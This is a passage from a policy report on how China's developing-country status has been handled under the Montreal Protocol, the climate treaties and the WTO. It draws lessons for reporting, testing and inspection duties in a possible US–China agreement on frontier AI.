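The best evidence that Washington was singling China out was that its proposal did not mention the same four countries and offered no rule for dealing with them later. Poland thought a whole group of countries no longer belonged in the category, and wanted to classify countries by the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. A general rule would have been fairer, but it would have given every country near the cut-off a reason to vote against it. Kuwait and Bahrain, both rich Gulf states with Article 5 status, spoke against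 the American proposal even though it would not have changed their status.

### Countries that changed their own status

Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted during the Nairobi meeting that parties had asked for reclassification several times, usually to leave Article 5. Sweden cited Malta, Cyprus, Croatia, Romania and Slovenia. All five joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013, and members must follow the EU's own strict rules on these chemicals. They gave up little by leaving Article 5, so their example is weak evidence of what might persuade China.

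In the EU emails, Germany and Finland disagreed about the status of two richer Asian economies. Germany counted Singapore among the countries that had kept Article 5 status, while Finland answered that Singapore and South Korea had changed theirs voluntarily. Germany was right, and both countries still follow the developing-country timetable for HFCs. Finland may have been thinking of the WTO, where Singapore and South Korea said in 2019 that they would not seek special treatment in future negotiations.

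France said that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, rich countries with developing-country status, had informally agreed not to request money from the Fund. They kept the later deadlines and did not have to pay into the Fund. Azerbaijan, by contrast, contributes to the Fund while still on the aid list, according to Sweden.

China has also accepted tougher terms than some other developing countries without changing category. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that China agreed during the Kigali talks to measure its cuts from its average consumption in 2020–22. Another group of developing countries held out for 2024–26, which gave them four more years to increase their consumption.

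### Whether China already forgoes HFC money

German officials believed that China had gone further. In October 2023 they wrote that a "backdoor agreement" between China and the United States, under which China voluntarily gave up money for phasing down HFCs, might continue. They also wrote that China and some other Article 5 countries already had a practice of forgoing support from the Fund.

The German notes are the only source for this claim, and they cite no Fund decision or Chinese statement. Other governments in the *Montreal Protocol* emails seem not to have known of any such arrangement. France suggested exploring the Saudi and Emirati model for China, and another delegation asked what would happen if China stopped receiving money. If the claim is true, China had privately conceded part of what the Senate wanted while publicly refusing to discuss its status.

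These remarks are compatible with the German account, because China could have given up HFC money while still drawing on the Fund for HCFCs. China did not mention a waiver in the Nairobi agenda debate, even though doing so would have helped answer the American complaint. It may not have wanted to publicize a concession that donors could then demand of other countries. The waiver is plausible but unconfirmed, so it is not yet a reliable precedent.

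The Fund's next budget may provide better evidence. The current one runs out at the end of 2026, and in November 2025 the parties agreed on the terms of a study of what developing countries will need in 2027–29, according to UNEP's *MOP37*. If China asks for HFC money in those years, it either never gave that money up or later reversed that decision.

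## China's status in the climate treaties, from fixed lists to self-chosen pledges

The climate treaties protect China's status more strongly than the ozone treaty does, because other governments cannot move China into the developed-country group without its consent. China has stayed outside that group since 1992, though it has since become the world's largest emitter of greenhouse gases. It now has climate targets anyway, because governments stopped using a list of countries to decide who must have them.

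### The annexes and the consent rule

The 1992 climate convention sorts countries by list instead of defining "developing country". Annex I names the industrialised states, including Russia and much of eastern Europe, and Annex II is a shorter list of the richer ones (United Nations, 1992). By 2002 the first list had 40 countries and the second 23, with the European Economic Community on both. Negotiators call all other members, including China, non-Annex I parties.

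Every party has to count its emissions and run a national climate programme. Annex I countries also had to adopt policies aimed at bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels, and Annex II countries have to help developing countries pay for their reports and measures. Annex I countries had six months to submit their first report, while China had three years, or longer if the money for the report came late. How much developing countries do depends partly on whether they receive money and technology, as in the amended Montreal Protocol.

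The convention called for a review of both lists by the end of 1998, but allowed changes only "with the approval of the Party concerned". Its general procedure for amending annexes lets three-quarters of the parties voting adopt a change if consensus fails, but exempts any party that objects within six months. So even if the consent rule lapsed after the 1998 review, China could still opt out of being reclassified.

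The lists have changed only for countries that wanted a change. Six European states, including the two successors to Czechoslovakia, joined Annex I in 1998. Turkey left Annex II in 2002, which ended its obligation to help fund developing countries' climate efforts. A country outside Annex I can also accept Annex I duties by giving notice, but China has never done so.

In 2011 Russia proposed a periodic review of the lists to reflect economic and technological change, according to a document from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). Governments were still consulting informally on the idea three years later in Lima, as Chiew and Chee reported in *COP*.

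By then the facts behind the lists had changed a good deal. The convention's preamble justified the lists on the grounds that developed countries had produced most past and current emissions and that emissions per person in developing countries were still fairly low. China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) put China's share of world emissions at 29%, more than the United States (16%) and the European Union (11%) combined. These figures probably cover only carbon dioxide, and China's share of all greenhouse gases was somewhat lower. China's emissions per person had also roughly caught up with the EU's.

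The argument from past emissions has held up better. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) describes the United States as the largest emitter of planet-warming gases in history.

### Kyoto's exemption and the Senate's answer

In Berlin in 1995, the convention's members opened talks on stronger commitments for Annex I countries and ruled out new ones for other countries. According to its text, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 followed from this "Berlin Mandate". It set binding emission limits for developed countries for 2008–12 but none for China.

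The Kyoto Protocol was more generous to China than the ozone treaty's grace period, because it set no date or threshold at which China's limits would begin. *Senate Report 105-54* lists "graduation requirements" for developing countries among the US government's proposals, but the final protocol had none.

The Senate objected before the negotiators had even finished. In July 1997 it adopted a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican, by 95 votes to 0 with five senators not voting, according to U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The text, in U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), names China first among the developing countries that the Berlin Mandate exempted. It predicts that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of the United States and other OECD members as early as 2015. The United States, it concludes, should not sign any agreement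 that:

- set new limits for Annex I countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period; or
- seriously harmed the American economy.

A scheduled limit on the growth of China's emissions would have met the first condition, which did not require China to make equal cuts or to leave the developing-country group. In 2022, by contrast, the Senate declared that China was not a developing country.

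The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* records that the Clinton administration would not submit the Kyoto Protocol until developing countries made commitments too. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

China's exemption left its fast-growing emissions without a limit and gave opponents in Washington an argument that no senator voted against. But the vote doesn't prove that a Chinese commitment would have won ratification. A senator could have supported the resolution because of the second condition alone, and opponents could have pointed to the cost of any serious limit on American emissions.

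### The 2014 announcement

Governments began to move away from Kyoto's design before the United States and China reached their agreement. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, many countries made voluntary pledges. China pledged to cut the carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. In Durban in 2011, governments decided to negotiate an agreement that would apply to all parties.

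Presidents Obama and Xi then announced their next targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The White House's *FACT SHEET* gives the American target as a cut in net greenhouse gas emissions of 26–28% from the 2005 level by 2025. China promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and that around 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The American target was an absolute cut, while China named a year for its peak but not a level, so its emissions could keep growing until then.

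For the Paris negotiations, the two presidents also endorsed the 1992 convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, and added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances". The addition suited both governments because China kept the principle, and with it the argument that rich countries owe more, while the United States got a standard that can change as a country grows richer. A country's place in the annexes could not change without its consent.

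In a second joint statement in September 2015, the presidents said the agreement should reflect differentiation "in relevant elements" and "in an appropriate manner". This allowed negotiators to treat developing countries differently from developed ones on some subjects and the same on others.

### Which duties converged in Paris

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 adopted the presidents' formula and does not use the annexes. It still refers to developed and developing countries but defines neither group. Article 4, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Paris Agreement* (2016), requires every party to submit a climate pledge, officially a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Each country decides what to put in its pledge, an arrangement known as self-differentiation.

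| Subject | Developed countries | Developing countries, including China |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a pledge every five years | Required | Required |
| Going further with each new pledge | Expected | Expected |
| Type of target | Should be an absolute cut across the whole economy | Encouraged to move towards an economy-wide target over time |
| Financial help for developing countries | Required | Voluntary |

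China has had the same duty as the United States or Germany to submit a pledge, but that duty is limited. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes the duties on cutting emissions as binding obligations of conduct. A country must prepare a pledge and pursue measures meant to achieve it, but it does not break the agreement merely by missing its target. She also finds "a nuanced form of differentiation" in the agreement, which fits the table's third row. Developed countries "should" lead with absolute cuts, and developing countries may move to such cuts later. Developing countries that lack capacity may also report in less detail.

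Self-chosen targets also made it easier for the United States to join. Obama joined the Paris Agreement without seeking the Senate's approval, and doing so would have been much harder if the agreement had imposed binding emission limits like Kyoto's.

An AI agreement could also use self-chosen pledges for some duties. The United States and China could each pledge its own rules for testing models before release, without anyone having to decide whether China was a developing country. Such pledges would work less well for limits on training, because a government that limits its AI developers may only let a rival overtake them, whereas a country that cuts its emissions does some good even if others do less. Each side would therefore want to know the other's training limit before accepting its own.

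### Who pays under the Baku decision

Governments agreed in 2009 that developed countries would mobilise $100 billion a year for developing ones. When negotiating a replacement for that goal in 2024, they had to decide whether China should also contribute. At talks in Colombia that April, developed countries argued that the group of contributors should reflect changes in countries' capacities, according to Bose's *Divergences on Contributors and Recipients of New Climate Finance Goal* (2024).

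The parties settled the matter in Baku, Azerbaijan, in November 2024. Three consecutive paragraphs in UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024) contain the compromise:

- Paragraph 8 sets a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead".
- Paragraph 9 encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily, including through aid to each other.
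- Paragraph 10 states that nothing in the other two "affects any Party's development or recipient status".

The third paragraph of the Baku decision matters most for China. It covers both a country's category and its right to receive money, so other governments cannot use a Chinese contribution under the decision as an argument for reclassifying China or cutting off its funding.

Developed countries also gained, because all climate-related lending by multilateral development banks can count towards the $300 billion. China is a shareholder in several of these banks, so some of the lending that its capital supports will count, whether or not China calls itself a developing country. Paragraph 9 does not specify whether China's direct aid would count.

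The poorer countries did worst. In their climate plans, they estimated their needs at $455–584 billion a year, but the decision only "calls on" public and private actors to raise finance to $1.3 trillion. Bomzan and Raman (2024), writing for Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries, complained in *Weak finance mobilisation goal of USD 300 billion per year by 2035* that the goal merely trebled the old one. A firm duty on China to pay might have been worth more to the countries that needed the money than solidarity over developing-country status, but the large developing countries did not want one.

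Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Baku conference that China had "provided and mobilised" 177 billion yuan (about $24.5 billion) since 2016 to help other developing countries deal with climate change. That averages a little under $3 billion a year, or about 1% of the new goal. Ding did not break the total down into grants, loans and private money, so it is hard to compare with what developed countries report. His phrase "provided and mobilised" is the one the Paris Agreement uses for the support that developed countries must report. China applied it to its own aid without accepting developed countries' obligations.

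The parties will review the decision in 2030, which gives them another chance to argue about who pays.

### China's 2035 target

In September 2025, Xi announced that China would cut its economy-wide net emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. He also promised to raise the non-fossil share of energy above 30%. The emissions pledge was China's first for an absolute cut, the kind of target that the Paris Agreement only encourages developing countries to adopt.

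The size of the cut is less impressive. Xi did not give a year or a level for the peak, so nobody can yet calculate how much China may emit in 2035. The International Energy Agency expects existing Chinese policies to cut energy-related carbon dioxide by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). That is about 15% of the roughly 12 billion tonnes China emits from energy each year. The comparison is rough, because the pledge also covers methane and other gases, but it suggests that China promised a smaller cut than it expects to make.

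Self-differentiation makes such caution likely. A government that chooses its own target has good reason to pick one it is sure to meet.

### COP31 and the position of the United States

China went into the 2026 climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, with demands mostly for rich countries. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that Li Gao, the head of China's delegation, listed developed countries' insufficient emission cuts and finance as "old problems" for the conference to address. He also wanted a detailed discussion of how those countries would deliver the $300 billion.

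The EU opposed adding a work programme on climate finance to the agenda but lost. Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which negotiate together as the BASIC group, then argued that the programme should focus on developed countries. The group also opposed carbon border taxes, which charge importers for the emissions from making their products.

The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without its planned political declaration, the Antalya Pact. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries separately objected to the finance terms. The last draft kept a goal of tripling finance for adapting to the effects of warming but dropped a figure of at least $120 billion a year, as Deng (2026) reported in *COP31 draft sidesteps fossil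 fuels as climate finance divides persist*.

China's delegation expressed "deep disappointment" and urged countries not to lose confidence in the process, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026). China's status did not cause the failure, because the vulnerable countries that rejected the pact are mostly developing countries and sided with Europe on fossil fuels.

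The United States did not send a delegation, for the second year in a row. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Until that exit, it remains a party to the convention and a member of Annex II, with a formal duty to help pay. Afterward, neither China nor the United States, the world's two largest emitters, will have such a duty under the climate treaties.

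The American exit also weakens the idea that treating China equally would have kept the United States in. The Paris Agreement removed most of what the Senate had objected to in 1997, and China has since pledged an absolute cut in emissions. President Trump, who calls global warming a "con job", withdrew anyway. A future president may rejoin, but negotiators cannot assume that a concession on China's status will secure lasting American participation.

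### Did Paris end the divide?

The case that Paris ended the divide between developed and developing countries is strongest on emissions. China had no emissions limits under Kyoto, but under Paris it submits pledges under the same article as every other country, while still classed as a developing country. The remaining difference is that developed countries should lead with absolute cuts, which matters less now that China has pledged an absolute cut too.

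Others argue that Paris only moved the divide to finance. Baku and Antalya support their main point, because China still refuses any duty to pay and insists that developed countries have one. But finance already divided countries in 1992, when only Annex II countries took on a duty to pay. Paris left that divide in place while largely closing the one on emission pledges.

China's conduct has changed more than its obligations. It gives climate aid but treats it as voluntary, and it has promised to cut emissions by an amount it chose itself. On this evidence, China might well accept the same reporting and testing duties as the United States in an AI agreement, particularly if it could help write them. It would probably resist a duty to pay for poorer countries' access to computing power and expertise, even if it was already providing some of both.

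## Reporting flexibility under the Paris Agreement and AI verification

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, China offered a voluntary pledge on its emissions but refused to let outsiders verify it. According to a transcript from the American Presidency Project, President Obama told the delegates that without some way to review commitments, any agreement would be "empty words on a page", but that the review "need not be intrusive or infringe upon sovereignty". The Los Angeles Times' *In Copenhagen, Obama urges action* reported that China's premier, Wen Jiabao, avoided the subject in his own speech and promised that China would "honor our word with real action". Western media reported that Wen then stayed away from a leaders' meeting because he was unhappy with the American demand, according to Dialogue Earth's *When China said no*. He sent a vice-minister instead.

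The two sides settled on softer wording in the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009). Developing countries would verify their own actions and report the results every two years. Other governments could examine those results through "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that would ensure respect for national sovereignty. International verification would apply only to actions that foreign donors had helped pay for, so China could keep outside inspectors away from anything it financed itself.

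That evening, Obama told reporters that verification would not be the problem, because the consultations would reveal much of what other countries needed to know and satellites could monitor a lot of the rest (The White House's *President Obama at Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009)).

China's objection in Copenhagen was about sovereignty, but the rules that governments later wrote for the Paris Agreement allow countries to report less mainly when they lack capacity.

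### How Article 13 works

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement sets up one reporting system for all parties. They agreed the details in Decision 18/CMA.1, adopted in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018 and published by the UNFCCC. The system works as follows:

1. Every country must submit a transparency report every two years, with an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track its pledge. The least developed countries and small island states may do so at their discretion.
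2. The decision lists specific points on which "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities" may report less. It contains no general exemption for developing countries.
3. Each developing country decides for itself whether it needs a given flexibility. It must name the provision, explain briefly what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will improve.
4. A team of experts from other countries reviews the report. The team may not question the country's decision to use a flexibility, its estimated dates, or whether it really lacks the capacity.
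5. Other governments then put written questions to the country and discuss its report at a public session.

The third and fourth steps matter most for China. The Paris Agreement doesn't define "developing country", so in practice China decides whether it counts as one and which flexibilities it uses, and the experts have to accept both decisions.

### Which flexibilities China used

China submitted its first report in December 2024. The table compares some of the rules with what China did. The information on China's actions comes from the Government of China's *First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024), except in the last row, where it comes from the officials who described the review afterwards.

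| Subject | Standard rule | Flexibility | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | Three, plus others in some cases | Six, without nitrogen trifluoride |
| Small sources that a country may leave out | Each below 0.05% of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower | 0.1% or 1 million tonnes | Left out some industrial uses of fluorinated gases |
| Years covered | Every year from 1990 | The pledge's reference year and every year from 2020 | 2005, 2020 and 2021 |
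| Most recent year | At most two years before the report | Three years | 2021 |
| Share of emissions used to pick out the main sources | 95% | 85% | Did not use the flexibility |
| Expert review of the first report | Visit to the country | Review from a central location | Central location |

China's own table covers eight flexibilities for the inventory and marks only one, the 85% threshold, as unused.

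Some of these concessions make very little difference to other countries. China emitted about 14.3 billion tonnes in 2021, before subtracting what its land and forests absorbed. The largest single source it may leave out is 0.007% of that total, and all such omissions together must stay below 0.2%, or about 29 million tonnes.

The missing years are a bigger loss, because other governments need data for those years to identify the emissions peak on which China's 2035 target depends. If China keeps reporting every second year with a three-year lag, they will have no official inventory for 2025 until the end of 2028.

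China's reasons vary in strength. It says it has no consistent annual data from 1990 for all sectors, and data on land use are largely unavailable. That is believable, and spending money now cannot create measurements that nobody took in 1990. China's reason is weaker for nitrogen trifluoride, a gas used to make chips and flat screens. It said it had no basic statistics on the gas, but later told Canada that it surveys producers of fluorinated gases every year, though the survey may not cover nitrogen trifluoride.

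China also gave no dates for improvement, though the decision asks for estimated time frames, which could be rough. The relevant column of its table contains plans to upgrade data "as appropriate", which isn't an estimate, or to decide about future reporting once surveys are done.

The review took place from 15 to 19 September 2025. *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, a set of slides by Gao, Ma and other Chinese officials, describes it as a "Centralized Review, flexibility applied" and counts more than 80 written questions from the experts. UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) reports that experts visited the country concerned in 35 of the 40 reviews completed by the end of that month.

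Other governments could still ask questions that the experts could not. According to UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), Japan and the European Union both asked in April 2026 why China's data were three years old. China told both, in identical words, that collecting the figures and having experts and ministries check them took too long. New Zealand asked about emissions forecasts, which China's first report had left out. China replied that its second report would not include them either, and that it was seeking money and technical help.

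The Chinese government does not appear to lack administrative capacity in general. According to Gao and colleagues, 32 ministries and departments and over 300 experts contributed to the report, which took more than 100 meetings. In July 2026 China hosted a workshop on transparency reports for 27 experts from 24 other developing countries, which covered the flexibility provisions, according to the treaty's secretariat, UN Climate Change (2026). But a country can be strong in one field and weak in another. When Canada asked whether China had used artificial intelligence to improve its inventory, China answered that it had not.

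Some of China's claims to need flexibility are probably honest and others may be made for convenience, but the Paris system provides no way to tell them apart. Governments could accept this partly because they have other evidence about emissions, such as fuel statistics and satellite images. For one ozone-depleting chemical, outside evidence revealed a violation that did not appear in official reports.

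### How air samples exposed the CFC-11 emissions

Developing countries had to stop producing CFCs by 2010. After that, CFC-11 should have leaked only from old foam and equipment, in slowly falling amounts. Montzka and colleagues, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), found that the gas's concentration in the air was falling more slowly than before. They calculated that annual world emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Reported production was close to zero, so somebody was probably making the gas in secret. Their monitoring stations were too far from the source to identify the country.

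In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from two stations downwind of the Chinese mainland, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When polluted air arrives, the CFC-11 concentration there jumps briefly. The team used computer models of the winds to work out where the air had been before each jump, and estimated which pattern of emissions would best explain all the measurements.

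The researchers found that eastern China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The researchers could not attribute the rest to particular places because too few stations are near other possible sources.

Air samples could trace CFC-11 emissions to provinces but not to individual factories. For *Blowing It* (2018), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, talked to Chinese foam manufacturers, and eighteen companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11.

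*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) estimates that emissions then fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes a year below the 2014–17 level. By then China had tightened its enforcement. The timing suggests that exposure worked, though the study measured only the gas and could not show why the factories had stopped.

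Even with such a good tracer, scientists took about five years from the start of the increase in 2013 to publish the evidence, and another year to name the region. China has also been reluctant to check its own inventory this way. It told Canada that its inventory team had compared its figures with estimates from air measurements, found those estimates too uncertain, and was not yet using them.

### What outsiders can see of AI training

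A training run emits nothing as distinctive as CFC-11 for outsiders to detect. Satellites can find a large data centre by its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and trade records can show roughly how many chips a country has imported. Neither shows whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to run existing ones for customers. A developer can also split a training run between several sites. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but by then training is over, and a government could choose not to release its most capable model.

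*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model test are genuine. Satellites help locate chips, but the other two tasks need evidence from inside the data centre.

One way to get that evidence is compute accounting. An operator declares all the work its chips did over a given period, and inspectors compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. If the declared work uses nearly all the capacity, too little is left for a hidden run. To stop the operator from inventing work, inspectors rerun a random sample and check that the results match. An honest operator may still fail an exact comparison, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers each time it handles the same input.

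*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, so that one might detect cheating that another missed. One layer consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. Much of the equipment either doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attempt to defeat it.

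*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An AI agreement signed in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on in-person inspections of data centres. China resisted outside checks at the Copenhagen climate talks, and in 2025 it used a flexibility under the Paris Agreement to avoid a visit much less intrusive than a data centre inspection.

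### Would lack of capacity excuse an AI duty?

If negotiators copied the Paris rule into an AI agreement, a developing country could report less about its frontier AI whenever it decided that it lacked the capacity to report more. This would make more sense for some duties than for others.

*Declarations of large training runs.* A run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and kept 40% busy for 90 days, uses about 3 × 10^25 operations. Any company that organises such a run knows these figures, since it has to pay for the chips and the electricity. A government might need a year or so to set up an office to collect them, but few companies train at this scale, so this is a much smaller task than counting the emissions of every farm and factory in China.

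The Paris flexibilities would also do more damage in a frontier AI agreement. Emissions change slowly, so an inventory for 2021 is still a fair guide to emissions in 2024. An AI declaration three years late would describe models that developers had long since replaced. Raising the reporting threshold would be risky too. An emissions source just under the threshold adds a negligible amount to a country's total, but a training run just under it produces a complete model, which better training methods might make as capable as models trained with more compute.

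When a model does something dangerous, a country can give a first warning with little more than a phone call. Finding out why it happened takes specialists, and some countries have few. It would be reasonable to give those countries longer to investigate the incident fully, much as the Paris rules give developing countries three months instead of one to comment on a draft review. Delaying the first warning would be much harder to defend, because people abroad may face the same danger within days if developers there use similar methods or if anyone can download the model.

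Lack of capacity is a more serious argument for flexibility on model tests. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs biologists, secure laboratories and often secret information about past weapons programmes. A country with excellent AI companies might still have no public body able to do this. That would justify help with testing, or permission to use another country's testers, but hardly the release of an untested model, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).

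Skill in testing also doesn't guarantee honesty. A developer could test a weakened version of its model and release the full one, so other governments would need proof that the tested model and the released model are the same.

*Site inspections.* Hosting an inspection takes very little capacity, because most of the work falls on the inspectors, or on independent auditors of the kind that Martin and Kelly propose. Yet the Paris rules let a developing country decline in-country review. This does limited harm for an emissions inventory, because reviewers mostly check methods and calculations, which they can do remotely. AI inspectors, however, would need to see which chips a site has, how they are connected and whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. If a country could choose a desk review instead, other countries would have to rely on its word for the facts they most wanted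 to check.

If a country has frontier developers, lack of capacity is a fair reason to give it help with testing and extra time to investigate incidents, but a poor reason to let it skip inspections or leave training runs out of its reports. Such gaps would also make rivals less likely to hold back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that neither rival is likely to do so unless it trusts the other to do the same.

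### Secrecy in China and the United States

A sceptic could answer that both governments would refuse an inspection to protect secrets rather than because they lacked staff. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable model and military work on the same racks, and foreign inspectors might learn enough to copy the model or attack the military work.

The history supports the sceptic. At the Copenhagen climate talks, China appealed to sovereignty, and nobody seriously doubted that it could measure its own coal use. The United States has been just as protective of its own sites. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspections, but its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Congress would probably want at least as much protection for AI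 companies as it gave chemical plants.

Technical monitoring could reduce the problem if a device could confirm that no large training run had taken place while keeping secret what the chips had been doing. But each side would have to trust the device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses how to detect hidden backdoors in hardware on a large scale, which would matter to a Chinese operator using American-designed chips and to an American operator installing monitors that Chinese engineers had approved. It also discusses how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. Engineers in China who told foreigners about a secret project would risk prison, as would Americans who disclosed a classified one.

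The Paris rules treat secrecy and capacity differently. A country may mark information it gives to the reviewers as confidential, and should then explain why it needs protection. The reviewers still see the information but must not publish it. The inventory rules also let any country, rich or poor, combine figures to protect business and military secrets. A country that says it lacks capacity doesn't have to show the reviewers anything, and they aren't allowed to test the claim.

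If an AI agreement copied both rules, a developing country with something to hide would do better to say it lacked the capacity to report than to say the information was confidential. China could claim incapacity, while the United States would have to argue openly for confidentiality. American negotiators and the Senate would notice this, and the Senate has twice voted without dissent against easier terms for China.

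A capacity clause would be safer if it covered only duties where capacity is a real problem, such as testing, and let reviewers ask for evidence. China might object, since the Paris Agreement has never required it to prove its claims that it lacks capacity. Secrecy rules would have to be the same for both countries and would probably be harder to agree on. Neither government has yet shown that it would let the other's inspectors into a frontier data centre.

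## How China kept the label and gave up new benefits at the WTO

At the WTO, China decides for itself whether it is a developing country, much as it decides which reporting flexibilities it needs under the Paris Agreement. In September 2025 it promised to stop asking for new benefits based on that status. Its officials insisted the same week that the status had not changed.

### What the status gives a member

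Members can declare themselves developing countries because the WTO agreements do not define the term. Only the least developed countries have to meet a test, which the WTO takes from the United Nations. In a reform paper, the United States (2026) cited the WTO secretariat's count of 157 provisions for special and differential treatment and a British estimate that more than 75% of members can use them.

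President Trump's July 2019 memorandum, *Reforming Developing-Country Status in the World Trade Organization*, lists benefits besides longer deadlines and softer commitments: longer use of safeguards (temporary import barriers), advantages in dispute procedures and the right to some export subsidies.

A country can hold developing-country status and make little use of it, as China did under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures. Each developing member sorts the agreement's provisions into three categories. It applies Category A at once, Category B after a delay, and Category C after a delay and with outside help. China put 94% of the provisions in Category A, four provisions in B and none in C, according to Kanth's summary for Third World Network (2025, in *Trade*) of the position paper China sent to the WTO in September 2025.

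### The terms China accepted in 2001

China joined the WTO in 2001 as a developing country, but on far stricter terms than most developing members had. Trade lawyers call these extra commitments "WTO-plus".

WTO rules exempt trade-distorting farm support up to a fixed share of the value of farm output, 5% for developed countries and 10% for developing ones. China agreed to a limit of 8.5%. It also promised not to subsidise farm exports, so it had already given up one of the benefits on Trump's list, at least in agriculture.

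China cites this history to show that it never enjoyed the full benefits of its status. Other governments had leverage in 2001, when China needed their approval to join and they could set terms for it alone. Once China was a member, it could block any change to the rules on status, because the WTO's practice is to decide by consensus.

### American pressure from 2019

In 2019 the United States argued that "export powerhouses" were claiming the same flexibilities as small, poor countries, and that this made new agreements too weak to be worth having. It proposed that four kinds of members should stop using special treatment in current and future negotiations:

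- members of the OECD, or applicants to join it;
- members of the G20, the group of large economies;
- countries that the World Bank classes as high-income;
- countries with at least 0.5% of world trade in goods.

Meeting one of these criteria was enough. China met two, because it belongs to the G20 and had nearly 13% of the world's goods exports. Countries could still call themselves developing under the proposal, so it was less demanding than the US Senate's position in 2022, when the Senate wanted China removed from the ozone treaty's list of developing countries.

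Trump's memorandum in July went further. It gave the US Trade Representative 90 days to make substantial progress. Without that progress, the United States would stop treating a WTO member as a developing country if the Trade Representative judged that it was claiming the status improperly. The United States might also refuse to support that member's entry to the OECD. Trump wrote that China "most dramatically illustrates the point", but he also named Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and several others.

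China, India and eight other countries had already rejected the American approach in a joint paper, arguing that it ignored the gap between industrialised and developing countries. Other members gave way between March 2019 and March 2020. Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica each said they would forgo special treatment in current and future negotiations, but kept their developing-country status. Shaw (2026), testifying to the US Congress, credited American efforts for the first three. The timing supports that, but China did not do the same until five years later.

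### Vaccines and fisheries

In its 2025 position paper, China listed earlier negotiations in which it had asked for little or nothing. Its claim about COVID-19 vaccines is better supported than its claim about fishing.

In June 2022 WTO members agreed to let developing countries override patents on COVID-19 vaccines. They encouraged developing countries that could already make the vaccines to promise not to use this waiver. China did not seek special treatment in those talks, according to its Ministry of Commerce's *China's Statement at October 6-7, GC Meeting* (2025). It already had vaccines of its own, so it gave up little.

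At the same conference, members agreed to ban some harmful fishing subsidies. That agreement entered into force on 15 September 2025, which China celebrated in its Ministry of Commerce's *Statement by China at the Special GC meeting* (2025). But China's promise on fisheries concerns the second phase of the talks, which covers subsidies that the 2022 agreement left out, and it depends on members properly addressing China's "core concerns". Nothing in Kanth's summary of the position paper suggests that China waived special treatment in the 2022 agreement.

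### What Li Qiang promised

Premier Li Qiang announced the decision in New York on 23 September 2025, at a meeting on the Global Development Initiative, China's development cooperation programme. He said China "will not seek new special and differential treatment in current and future WTO negotiations", according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025). Li Yihong, then China's senior envoy in Geneva, explained the decision's limits the next day, and the position paper added more.

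| Li Qiang's wording | What China gave up | What China kept |
|---|---|---|
| "New" treatment | Special terms in agreements that members have yet to conclude | Its rights under existing agreements, including its accession terms |
| "Current and future" negotiations | Requests in today's talks and in later ones | "Agreed solutions" already reached in today's talks |
| Negotiations at the WTO | Nothing outside the WTO | Its rights in every other organisation and treaty |
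| "As a responsible major developing country" | Nothing | Its status |

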